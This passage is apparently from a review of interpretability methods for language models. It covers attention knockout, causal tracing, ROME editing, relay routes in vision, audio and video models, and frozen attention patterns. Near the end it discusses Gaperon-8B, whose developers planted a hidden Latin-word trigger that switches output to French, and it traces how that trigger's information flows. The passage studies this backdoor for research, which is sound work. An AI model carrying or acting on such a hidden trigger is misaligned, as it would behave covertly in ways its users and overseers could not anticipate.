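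The attention layers raise the answer's rank rather than only copying a word that already dominates the subject's vector. Where an extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th in that vector on average, but first in the attention update. A few very low ranks could account for much of this average. Attention weights only scale what each head carries from a token, so the change in rank must depend on the heads' OV circuits, on which heads attend to the subject, or on what the heads carry from other tokens.

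Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment of the subject. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors in the attention layers with those from an earlier layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. This substitution changes both the keys and the values at the subject, so the result doesn't show whether the heads attended to the subject less or attended to it as usual but carried less useful information.

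Some heads seem to store facts in their weights. Multiplying a head's V and O matrices by the token embeddings on both sides shows which output tokens the head would promote for each input token. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". The mappings in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. They are approximate because, when the model runs, a head receives the enriched vector rather than the token's original embedding.

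From these experiments Geva and colleagues built a three-step account of recall:

1. Early MLP layers add many related attributes to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. The last token attends to the subject, and attention heads extract the attribute that fits the relation.

Knockout supports the order of the second and third steps, but most of the evidence about what information moves comes from vocabulary projection. This method treats a vector as if no more layers followed, and it is least accurate in early layers. The attributes rate could therefore rise partly because later vectors are easier to project. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole rise, since the rate also increases in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate.

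Projection can also miss information. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) instead used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. They found entities in early layers that were not among the top tokens under projection.

### Causal tracing and the problem of editing

A year before the knockout study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to look for facts in the model. This method runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, the experimenter keeps the same noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first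 run, then measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These figures are based on probability. Zhang and Nanda's reversal in the same model shows that using logit difference instead can change which of the subject's tokens look most important.

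Causal tracing and knockout can point to different layers without contradicting each other, because causal tracing finds states that are enough to recover the answer, while knockout finds transfers of information that the answer depends on. Suppose "Music" holds the relevant information from layer 15 onward, and "by" attends to it around layer 30. Restoring the vector at "Music" in layer 20 would then recover the answer, but blocking attention from "by" to "Music" would have an effect only around layer 30.

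Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts and retrieve them at the subject's last token. To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well and held for rephrased prompts, which seemed to confirm their conclusion.

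Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that edits don't work better in the layers that tracing identifies for each fact. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well ROME replaced the old answer, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

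ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. So a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

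In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a related explanation based on experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name. In the layers they skipped, they substituted vectors from a matching prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers to process "Angela Merkel".

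Recalling most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper in the model, that could produce the same answer. If the name has to go through several transformations, an edit may work by changing any one that is necessary, wherever the fact is stored. The alternative sets resemble the backup heads that appear after ablation, and they make it harder to assign a fact to a single layer.

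### Does the relation arrive before the subject?

Later studies consistently found that information about the subject reaches the last token fairly late. This holds even in Mamba models, which replace attention with a running state that each layer updates as it processes the text. Researchers can still calculate how much each earlier token contributes to a later one through this state. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen contributions to zero, using 672 facts that every model in their main comparison recalled correctly.

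In both generations of Mamba, as in GPT-2, blocking information from the subject did the most damage in layers somewhat past the middle. Llama 3 and Mistral showed a similar pattern. Renormalisation can't explain the damage in Mamba, because a Mamba layer's weights don't have to sum to one, so zeroing one contribution doesn't enlarge the others in that layer.

GPT-2 depended most on the relation's tokens in very early layers, while Mamba depended most on them in late layers. One result also suggests caution in interpreting changes in probability. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from using its own contribution in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the right answer's probability rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They have no explanation for this.

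The order is also less clear in multilingual models. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 on facts in English and up to ten other languages. Blocking attention to the subject again did the most damage in later layers. But blocking the other tokens did damage throughout the models, and in EuroLLM and mT5 the effect had two peaks, one early and one late. The late peak in EuroLLM might come from blocking the prompt's first token rather than the relation. The first token is among those blocked unless the prompt begins with the subject, and Endy and colleagues found that blocking it did the most damage in the final layers of Llama 3 and Mistral.

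Fierro and colleagues say that knockout alone can't show how the relation reaches the last token. They therefore took the vector at the last token of a prompt in one language and inserted it into a prompt about a different subject in another language. In the two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM, this vector came to represent the relation first and the language of the answer later. Vectors from later layers carried the answer itself. The relation therefore came before the answer, even though the knockout curves overlapped.

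Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found a similar order in Llama-3.2-3B using vocabulary projection. Given "The official religion in Thailand is", the last token's vector should project first to "religion" and then to "Buddhism". At layer 16, a word for the relation ranked first in 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. The English answer ranked first most often at layer 21, even when the prompt was in another language. Later layers then converted the answer into the prompt's language.

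This sequence often broke down. The model answered 21.3% of the multilingual questions correctly. In about a fifth of its errors, it had reached the right answer in English but failed to convert it, and in the rest it never reached that answer. To test the conversion step, Lu and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's vectors on translation prompts and on recall prompts, and added it at layer 21. When the English answer was right, the share of correct final answers rose from 40% to 68%. This intervention provides stronger evidence than projection alone because it changes the model's output.

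### Which layers do the work?

In the three-step account, MLP layers enrich the subject and attention extracts the answer. This division of labour has held up less well than the claim that information moves late from the subject.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the causal tracing experiment on several model families, using 100 facts for each model. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token helped most. In Qwen models and Qwen-based versions of DeepSeek-R1, restoring early attention outputs helped more.

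A second test initially seemed to contradict this. After restoring the subject's vector, Choe and colleagues reset Qwen's early attention layers to their corrupted outputs, and the recovery barely shrank. They argue that this procedure failed to suppress attention properly. When they instead zeroed the updates at the subject's last token in five consecutive layers, attention again mattered more than MLP layers for producing related words. Early attention may matter in these models because it gathers the pieces of a name at its last token, in which case it would prepare for recall rather than store the facts.

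Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens and can attend in both directions, so the timing of recall may differ in them. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), restoring the subject's vectors recovered most of the answer through about layer 24, while restoring the vector at the masked position did almost nothing. Between layers 25 and 28, the two effects swapped. The fact appears to stay at the subject's position for most of the network, then move to the answer's position within a few layers.

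Extraction doesn't always happen in attention layers either. Even in GPT-2 XL, MLP updates at the last token yielded the answer in 31.3% of queries. Fierro and colleagues found that MLP layers were prominent in extraction in XGLM and EuroLLM and, for most languages, often yielded the answer when no earlier attention layer had done so, though attention still dominated in English. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards treating recall as the sum of several mechanisms.

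### Questions that take two steps

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon before naming Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. They removed questions that a model could still answer when either the song or the word "performer" was missing, since a correct answer might then be a guess based on fame or association.

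The models appear to carry out recall twice. In questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, Patchscopes first detected John Lennon, or the equivalent intermediate answer, at the end of "Imagine" around layer 8 on average. It first detected the final answer at the last token around layer 17. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token to the end of "Imagine" in windows of seven layers. At least one of three methods, knockout and two decoding methods, detected a transfer between these positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. Because these figures combine all three methods, they don't show how often knockout alone changed the answer.

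The second step looks different from recall of a single fact in GPT-2 XL. In all six models, MLP updates at the last token yielded the answer more often than attention updates did. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, the rates were 68.5% and 28.8% of correctly answered questions. This makes sense if the middle layers pass "John Lennon" to the last token and later MLP layers there retrieve his wife's name. The difference from GPT-2 XL may also be partly due to the choice of models.

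Models often failed on two-step questions even though they could answer each step separately. In these cases, the first step tended to finish later and information tended to move to the last token earlier. Biran and colleagues suspected that the second lookup was starting in layers that no longer held the necessary fact. They therefore copied a vector from a later layer to the same token in an earlier layer and reran the rest of the model. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. However, they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs. Some of the corrections may be due to chance, and a user wouldn't know in advance which pair to choose.

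### When the prompt contains the answer

A model can rely much less on recall from its weights when the prompt contains the answer. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B and Phi-2 factual questions preceded by a short passage that stated the answer once. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%, while blocking its attention to the answer in the passage lowered the probability by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2.

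The models clearly relied more on the passage than on the subject in the question, but they may still have used information about the subject. If the passage also named it, the last token could get that information from there.

Wadhwa and colleagues also report that the causal tracing effect of MLP layers at the subject's last token was about five times smaller with the passage than without it. That comparison is less convincing because they added noise to both the passage and the subject when the passage was present, but only to the subject when it was absent. Restoring the subject therefore had to make up for more noise when the passage was present.

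### Facts that change over time

Some subject-relation pairs have different correct answers at different times. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid but would be Juventus if the year were 2020. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama.

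In all four, blocking the subject's tokens from attending to the year impaired recall when done in early to middle layers. Blocking the last token from attending to the year impaired recall from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation's tokens from attending to the year had little effect. The year therefore influences the answer in two ways, by changing the subject's vector and by reaching the last token directly. For most queries, both routes contributed and their effects added up.

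Niwa and colleagues tested what the year changes at the subject by copying the vector at the end of the name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. In the Ronaldo example, copying the vector from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt would make Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely. On average, the answers for other years hardly changed. A general "year" signal estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Enrichment therefore depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the name, and can favour one answer before the last token attends to the subject.

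Niwa and colleagues also found that replacing the relation changed which heads attended from the last token to the subject far more than replacing the year did. They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation and, on other prompts, removed only what these heads carried from the end of the name to the last token. They report that these heads causally support the right answer. This suggests that the relation selects an attribute partly by changing which heads attend to the subject, since heads with different OV circuits can carry different information from the same vector.

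## Does information reach the answer directly or through other tokens?

Most knockouts used to study factual recall stopped the last token of a prompt from attending to an earlier one, so they tested only the direct route between the two. Information can also travel indirectly, when a third token attends to the earlier token in an early layer and the last token attends to the third token in a later layer. In Niwa and colleagues' experiments, for example, the year affected the answer partly by changing the subject's vector.

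### A relay between three tokens

Suppose a prompt contains token A, then token B, then the last token. In layer 5, a head at B attends to A and adds A's information to B's vector. In layer 20, a head at the last token attends to B and picks that information up:

A → B (layer 5) → last token (layer 20)

Blocking the last token's attention to A in the late layers has no effect, because the last token gets A's information through B. A is still essential, because without it B would have nothing to relay. Blocking the last token's attention to B does damage the answer, but an experimenter who tested only that connection might wrongly conclude that the information originated at B.

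Blocking attention across a wider window of layers reduces the leakage that Geva and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't reduce this problem, because information relayed through other tokens bypasses the blocked edge in every layer.

A null result therefore shows only that the model can produce the answer without that edge in those layers. The information may have arrived earlier or through another token, or the model may have switched to a route it doesn't normally use. If controls rule out general damage, a clear drop shows that the answer depends on the edge. It doesn't show that the information originated at the attended token, and other routes may also contribute.

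### Blocking three sets of edges

An experimenter can separate the routes with three knockouts, one for the direct route and one for each half of the relay. The table shows the results to expect if the model can't switch routes, except in the row where either route is enough.

| How the information travels | Last token can't read the source | Relay tokens can't read the source | Last token can't read the relay tokens |
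|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | Large drop | Little change | Little change |
| Through relay tokens | Little change | Large drop | Large drop |
| By both routes, and either is enough | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| By both routes, and both are needed | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |

A source that doesn't matter would also produce three null results. Blocking both routes at once distinguishes it from a source whose information can reach the answer by either route alone.

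The last column is the hardest to interpret, because relay tokens usually carry information of their own. When a model answers a question about an image, the likely relay tokens are the words of the question. Blocking access to them could make the answer worse even if they relayed nothing from the image.

### Questions about images

Vision-language models convert an image into a long series of tokens and process them together with the text. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) applied the three knockouts to three such models, in all layers at once. One test shows photographs of two objects and asks whether one is to the left of, to the right of, on or under the other, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored only 29.1%, so the table gives its results on a second set of two-object scenes instead.

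| Model and test | Normal accuracy | Last token can't read the image | Question can't read the image | Last token can't read the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, first set | 99.5% | 0.0 | −40.5 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, first set | 98.8% | −0.5 | −27.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, second set | 94.6% | −9.6 | −41.2 | −6.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, second set | 67.4% | −2.7 | −42.4 | −38.2 |

On the first set, Qwen's last token didn't need to attend to the image, but the words of the question did. Without that attention, the model still scored 59%, well above chance, so some visual information must have reached the answer another way.

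LLaVA's results fit a path in which information moves from the image to the question, then to the last token. Blocking the first step reduced its accuracy to exactly 25%, and blocking the second reduced it nearly as much. But blocking the second step did not reduce Qwen's accuracy on the first set. Salazar and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Information may have moved directly from the image to the last token instead, or it may have passed through special tokens, the formatting markers in a chat prompt, which they had left unblocked. They leave the explanation to future work.

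Special tokens probably played some part. The blocked words contain the question, and the image tokens come before it, so they can't carry any information about it. A last token that could attend only to the image would therefore have no information about the question, but special tokens after the question could have passed it on. Perhaps the model could infer the question from such simple scenes, but that would be harder with more varied photographs, and the same knockout didn't reduce Qwen's performance on two sets of those either.

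The unblocked special tokens also complicate a broader claim in the study. When Qwen had to name a shape in a simple drawing, none of the three knockouts lowered its accuracy. Salazar and colleagues therefore tried activation patching. They ran the model on one drawing but replaced the vectors of the question's tokens with those from a run on a drawing of a different shape. The answer always matched the drawing, not the patched vectors. On a similar test of spatial relations, it matched the patched vectors 98% of the time.

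From this they conclude that the model normally reads a shape directly from the image and falls back on the question's tokens when the direct route is blocked. They also point out that knockout tests whether a model needs a route, while patching tests whether it normally uses it. But they didn't patch the special tokens either. If those tokens normally carry the shape to the last token, neither the knockouts nor the patching would have any effect, and the model would not have to switch routes. Stopping the special tokens from reading the image would test this.

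The normal route seems to depend on more than the type of question. When Qwen was asked where an object was in an image, its answers never followed the patched question for simple drawings but followed it 90% of the time for photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also made the question's tokens more important for recognising objects.

Knockout can also show that information passes through other tokens by repairing wrong answers. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen et al., 2026) added five irrelevant images to questions about a single image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then failed 2,323 questions that it had answered correctly without them. Blocking attention from text tokens to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 repaired 47% of these failures. Blocking attention to those images only from the token that produces the answer repaired 3%. The interference seems to reach the answer mainly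 through other text tokens.

General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because it would rarely turn wrong answers into right ones. The knockout that corrected 47% of the failures made only 5% of the answers wrong that had stayed correct despite the irrelevant images.

### When the question comes before the image

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) investigated why several vision-language models do worse when the question comes before the image. In all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked attention from the position that produces the answer, and they tested the model on 250 yes/no items. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

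| Answer position can't read | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| The question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| The image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| A random span of text of the same size | −0.8 | +0.4 |

Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer position reads the question only when the question comes after the image. This holds for direct reading, but they acknowledge that when the question comes first, all the image tokens can attend to it and pass its information on. The null result for the question therefore doesn't show that the model ignored it, and some of the 9.6 points lost by blocking the image may reflect lost information about the question.

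Other evidence does suggest that too little of the question gets through. Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the lost accuracy without any change to the model.

### Sound and video

The balance between direct and relayed information also varies by task in audio models. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided the tokens into audio, prompt and answer groups and blocked attention between them in windows of five layers. They tested four models on speech transcription and multiple-choice questions about recordings.

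Transcription generally suffered most when the answer tokens couldn't attend to the audio. For the multiple-choice questions, stopping either the prompt tokens from attending to the audio or the answer tokens from attending to the prompt usually did more damage than stopping the answer tokens from attending to the audio. This makes sense because each word of a transcript comes from a different moment in the recording, while a multiple-choice answer may depend on a few facts that the prompt tokens can gather in advance.

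The effect sizes and the layers involved varied considerably between models. In one of them, Step-Audio-R1, transcription also got noticeably worse when the answer tokens couldn't attend to the prompt. This could mean that the prompt tokens relay information about the speech, or only that the answer tokens lose access to the instructions.

Most visual information in video models also seems to reach the answer through the prompt's text tokens. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had two models choose between a correct description of a video and a slightly altered one. With the video, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 67% of the time when the descriptions differed in a spatial detail and 81% when they differed in a cause. Without the video, its accuracy fell to 54% and 62%, drops of about 13 and 19 points. Stopping the prompt's text from attending to the video caused most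 of that loss, lowering accuracy by 11.75 and 15.5 points. Stopping the response from attending to the video changed accuracy by less than half a point.

The two descriptions in the prompt mattered much more than the instruction to choose between them. When the descriptions differed in the order of events, the model was right only 43% of the time even with the video, which is worse than guessing. The effects of knockout are therefore hard to interpret in those cases.

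A relay can have more than one step. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) studied multiple-choice questions about videos and found that the last token got most of its information from the correct option. For questions about actions and changes of scene, that option got its information mainly from the video directly. For questions about how an object moved or how many objects were moving, information went from the video to the wording of the question, then to the option, and then to the last token. Blocking only the option's attention to the video could therefore miss part of the route.

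Kim and colleagues then kept only the routes they had identified, each in a limited range of layers, and blocked the rest. The last token could no longer attend to the video in any layer. A version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B trained on videos scored 51.2% with 42% of its attention edges left, compared with 51.5% with no edges blocked and 40.1% with the same number of edges kept at random.

This test improves on separate knockouts because it closes alternative routes at the same time, including ones nobody has thought to test. Kim and colleagues had chosen the routes using questions from the same benchmark, which may have helped the model's score, but the model lost only one point on a second benchmark. These routes are therefore enough, though the intact model may also use others.

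### Dating a transfer

Sliding windows show roughly when a transfer happens, but they can miss information that moves again in another layer. Cumulative masking avoids this by blocking an edge in a growing range of layers. The range can extend forward from the first layer or backward from the last.

In the three-token example, the last token reads B only in layer 20. Working forward, blocking this edge has no effect until the block includes layer 20. Working backward from the last layer, the effect appears at the same point. The two directions give different results if the last token can read B in both layer 10 and layer 20:

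| If reading B in layers 10 and 20 is | Working forward, damage begins at | Working backward, damage begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant, so either is enough | Layer 20 | Layer 10 |
| Cumulative, so both are needed | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |

In *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025) blocked attention from all text tokens to the video in every layer beyond a chosen depth. In four models, this did little harm if the block started about 60% of the way through the layers, so nearly all the visual information needed for the answer must already have reached the text tokens by then. Because the block covered every text token, the result shows where the transfer ends regardless of which tokens relay the information, but it doesn't identify those tokens.

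Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The developers of this 32-layer model had planted a trigger during training: three Latin words, or nine tokens, that make the model continue an English text in French. Working through the layers in both directions, they set the trigger tokens' keys and values to zero in a growing set of layers and measured how strongly the model still favoured French. Unlike an attention mask, this leaves some attention on the trigger tokens, because a zero key gives a score of zero rather than minus infinity.

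Zeroing only late layers had no effect. Extending the intervention back towards layer 17 gradually weakened the preference for French, so the model seems to finish reading the trigger around that layer. When the zeroing instead started at layer 0 and extended forward, the preference disappeared immediately and did not return as more layers were added.

The zeroing in layer 0 may have disrupted an early exchange among the trigger tokens, because it also kept them from attending to one another. They seem to need this exchange, since scrambling the pieces of the Latin words nearly always disabled the trigger, while most changes to word order did not. The layer 0 result therefore probably doesn't show when the trigger's information reaches the last token. When Kulumba and colleagues instead restored the last token's vector, one layer at a time, they found that this token received the trigger's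 information mainly in layers 3 to 7. Attention in layer 17 also contributed, but how much varied widely between prompts.

### What do the relay tokens hold?

These experiments provide good evidence that blocking the direct edge can leave an answer intact even when the source matters, and that the usual route depends on the task. They give much weaker evidence about what information travels along that route. In Salazar and colleagues' spatial test, the knockout results could be the same whether the words of the question held the finished answer, the positions of both objects or a general description of the picture.

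Blocking a relay token's attention to the source changes the relay token's key as well as its value, so the block can also affect where the last token attends. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the words "begins" and "ends" in a question attended to the relevant moments of a video. When the researchers blocked attention between frames, which changed what the video tokens contained, the two words attended mostly to nearby video tokens instead.

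Patching can provide some evidence about what information tokens hold. Salazar and colleagues replaced drawings of a single shape with random noise, but gave the question's tokens the vectors they had when the model was given the drawing. For questions about where the shape was, Qwen's top answer was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, compared with 184 when it was given the drawing. Yet the correct direction always ranked above the other three. The question's tokens held information about the shape's position, but this wasn't enough to reproduce the model's normal answers.

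Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to look for particular information in a token's vector. Zhang and colleagues joined two music clips and asked Audio-Flamingo-Next about their genres. The model answered only 35% of the questions correctly. A probe could identify each clip's genre from the prompt tokens with about 90% accuracy, so the model often failed to use information that was present.

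Probes can also miss information that the model uses. In layers 17 to 26 of Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues' probes classified the last token's vector as English even when the model was about to switch to French. But replacing the last token's vector in either layer 15 or the final layer with one from a prompt without a working trigger removed about 95% of the trigger's effect.

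## How are attention patterns frozen, and what does that isolate?

After a head ablation or an attention knockout, later heads may attend to different tokens as well as carry different information. Pattern freezing rules out the first of these changes, because the experimenter records where every head attends in one run and imposes those weights in another. Elhage and colleagues describe the method as a thought experiment with two runs:

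1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved weights in place of the ones that softmax would produce. Each head still computes its values from whatever vectors reach it.

If nothing else changes, the second run gives the same output as the first. The method is useful when the experimenter also changes something in the second run, such as a token or the output of an earlier head. Queries and keys affect only the attention weights, which are frozen, so the change can reach later tokens only through the values.

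### Why a frozen model is linear

Suppose a model has one attention layer and no MLP layers, and ignore normalisation for now. The logits at token i are then

logitsᵢ = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ (U Oʰ Vʰ E tⱼ)

Here tⱼ represents token j's vocabulary word, E turns tⱼ into the token's starting vector, and U turns a final vector into logits. The first term is the direct path, which depends only on the current token. The second term sums the contributions of each head h from each token j.

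The matrices are fixed after training, so the attention weights aʰᵢⱼ are the only source of nonlinearity. In a normal run, each weight depends on every token that token i can attend to. Freezing the attention patterns makes these weights constant, so the logits become a linear function of the tokens. One can then compute each token's contribution separately and add the contributions to get the exact logits. These contributions hold only for the prompt that supplied the patterns, because another prompt would produce different attention weights.

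A second attention layer adds a term for every chain of two heads. If head g in the first layer carries information from token k to token j, and head h in the second layer carries it on to token i, the chain contributes

aʰᵢⱼ aᵍⱼₖ (U Oʰ Vʰ Oᵍ Vᵍ E tₖ)

With frozen patterns, a chain of heads still multiplies tₖ by a constant, so the model stays linear however many attention layers it has. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head because it has its own combined pattern and OV circuit. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that reads from two tokens back.

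MLP layers break this linearity. For example, a neuron might output the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise. If two heads each add 1 to its input, the neuron outputs 0.5, but with either head alone it outputs 0. The 0.5 is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from the two heads, even when both attention patterns are frozen.

Layer normalisation is easier to deal with. It subtracts a vector's average, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies a fixed scaling and shift. Only the division is a problem, because the divisor depends on the vector. Elhage and colleagues treat the divisor as a number that rescales every path through that point equally. Recording this number in the first run and reusing it in the second makes the step linear too.

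### Removing a head without moving attention

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, combined freezing with head ablation. In a full ablation, they set a head's output to zero and recomputed everything after it. In a "pattern-preserving" ablation, they saved all the attention patterns from a normal run, then zeroed the head's output in a second run that used those patterns. Later heads attended to the same tokens, but the vectors they read lacked the ablated head's contribution.

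In an attention-only model, ablating a head with the attention patterns frozen subtracts every term that contains the head from the logits, apart from the effect of normalisation. For a first-layer head, these terms are its own path to the logits and all the two-head chains that begin with it. A full ablation also changes the attention weights in later layers, so its effect doesn't correspond to a fixed set of terms.

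The two ablations can therefore give very different results for the same head. Fully ablating the earlier head that an induction head depends on would make the induction head attend to the wrong place, while a pattern-preserving ablation would leave its attention unchanged, so the earlier head could look almost irrelevant. Like any head ablation, pattern-preserving ablation also doesn't separate routing from content within the ablated head.

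Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. They ablated heads one at a time in small models with one to six layers, at many points during training.

In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the time these heads formed until the end of training. This evidence is unusually strong because all in-context learning in these models must come from heads, and the heads' contributions are nearly additive. The direct path can't contribute because it depends only on the current token.

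Surprisingly, removing most of the other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the earlier text, so when an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, the model relies more on the earlier text. Because the measure is a difference between two losses, it can improve while the model gets worse.

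They found similar results in small models with MLP layers but consider them only suggestive. Removing a head might disrupt neurons that have little to do with its normal role, which would exaggerate its importance. Or either of two heads might supply the information a neuron uses, so that removing just one has little effect. They did not ablate heads in their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because the computation required rises steeply with size.

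### Measuring chains of heads

A two-layer model with 12 heads in each layer has 144 possible two-head chains. An experimenter can't simply set a chain to zero, because it never appears as a separate vector in the model. Elhage and colleagues found a way to measure all chains of a given length together by running the model several times on the same text, with the patterns frozen after the first run:

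| Run | What the heads add to the residual stream | What reaches the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their normal outputs | Everything |
| 2 | Nothing | The direct path |
| 3 | The outputs they computed in run 2 | The direct path and single heads |
| 4 | The outputs they computed in run 3 | All of these and chains of two heads |

In run 2, every head still computes an output, but the experimenter saves it instead of adding it to the residual stream, so these outputs depend only on the starting vectors. In run 3, the experimenter adds the saved outputs, and the heads compute new ones. The second-layer heads now receive the first layer's saved outputs, so their new outputs include chains of two heads. Each further run allows chains one head longer, and the fall in loss from one run to the next measures what the longer chains add.

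In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, two-head chains reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the benefit from attention came from single heads, especially those in the second layer. They later found a bug in a separate analysis of how strongly the heads' weights were connected, and the corrected analysis showed more connections than they had first reported. The loss measurements became more valuable as a result, because the bug did not affect them.

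The algorithm measures only chains in which one head passes on content that another head wrote. Freezing the patterns preserves all of the first-layer heads' normal influence on where second-layer heads attend, and the model's induction heads depend on that influence. The small effect therefore doesn't mean that the two layers work independently.

### Splitting a change into routing and content

Freezing can also show why a head's output differs between two inputs. Suppose a change to the prompt affects both where the toy head attends and what it finds there:

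| Token read | Weight before | Weight after | Effect if read alone, before | Effect if read alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject token | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Last token itself | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The head's contribution to the right answer's logit falls from 2.1 to 0.4. To find out why, one can combine each set of weights with each set of contents:

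| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Old content** | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| **New content** | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Changing only the content lowers the output by 0.8, and changing only the weights lowers it by 1.5. These sum to 2.3, but making both changes lowers the output by only 1.7. The difference of +0.6 is the interaction between the two changes, which is positive here because the two losses overlap. Once the head gives the subject a weight of only 0.1, the subject's lost information matters much less.

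If cⱼ is the effect of reading token j alone, and a prime marks the values after the change, the general formula is

change in output = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) cⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼ (c′ⱼ − cⱼ) + Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)(c′ⱼ − cⱼ)

The three sums are the routing, content and interaction terms. The formula is exact for a single head, and it also holds for the whole output vector if cⱼ stands for O V xⱼ.

Many analyses report only two terms, which means that one of them has to absorb the interaction:

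| Treatment of the interaction | Routing | Content | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported separately | −1.5 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Counted as content | −1.5 | −0.2 | |
| Counted as routing | −0.9 | −0.8 | |

All three versions add up to −1.7, but routing accounts for 88% of the fall in the second row and 53% in the third. Replacing the weights first and the content second gives the second row, and the opposite order gives the third.

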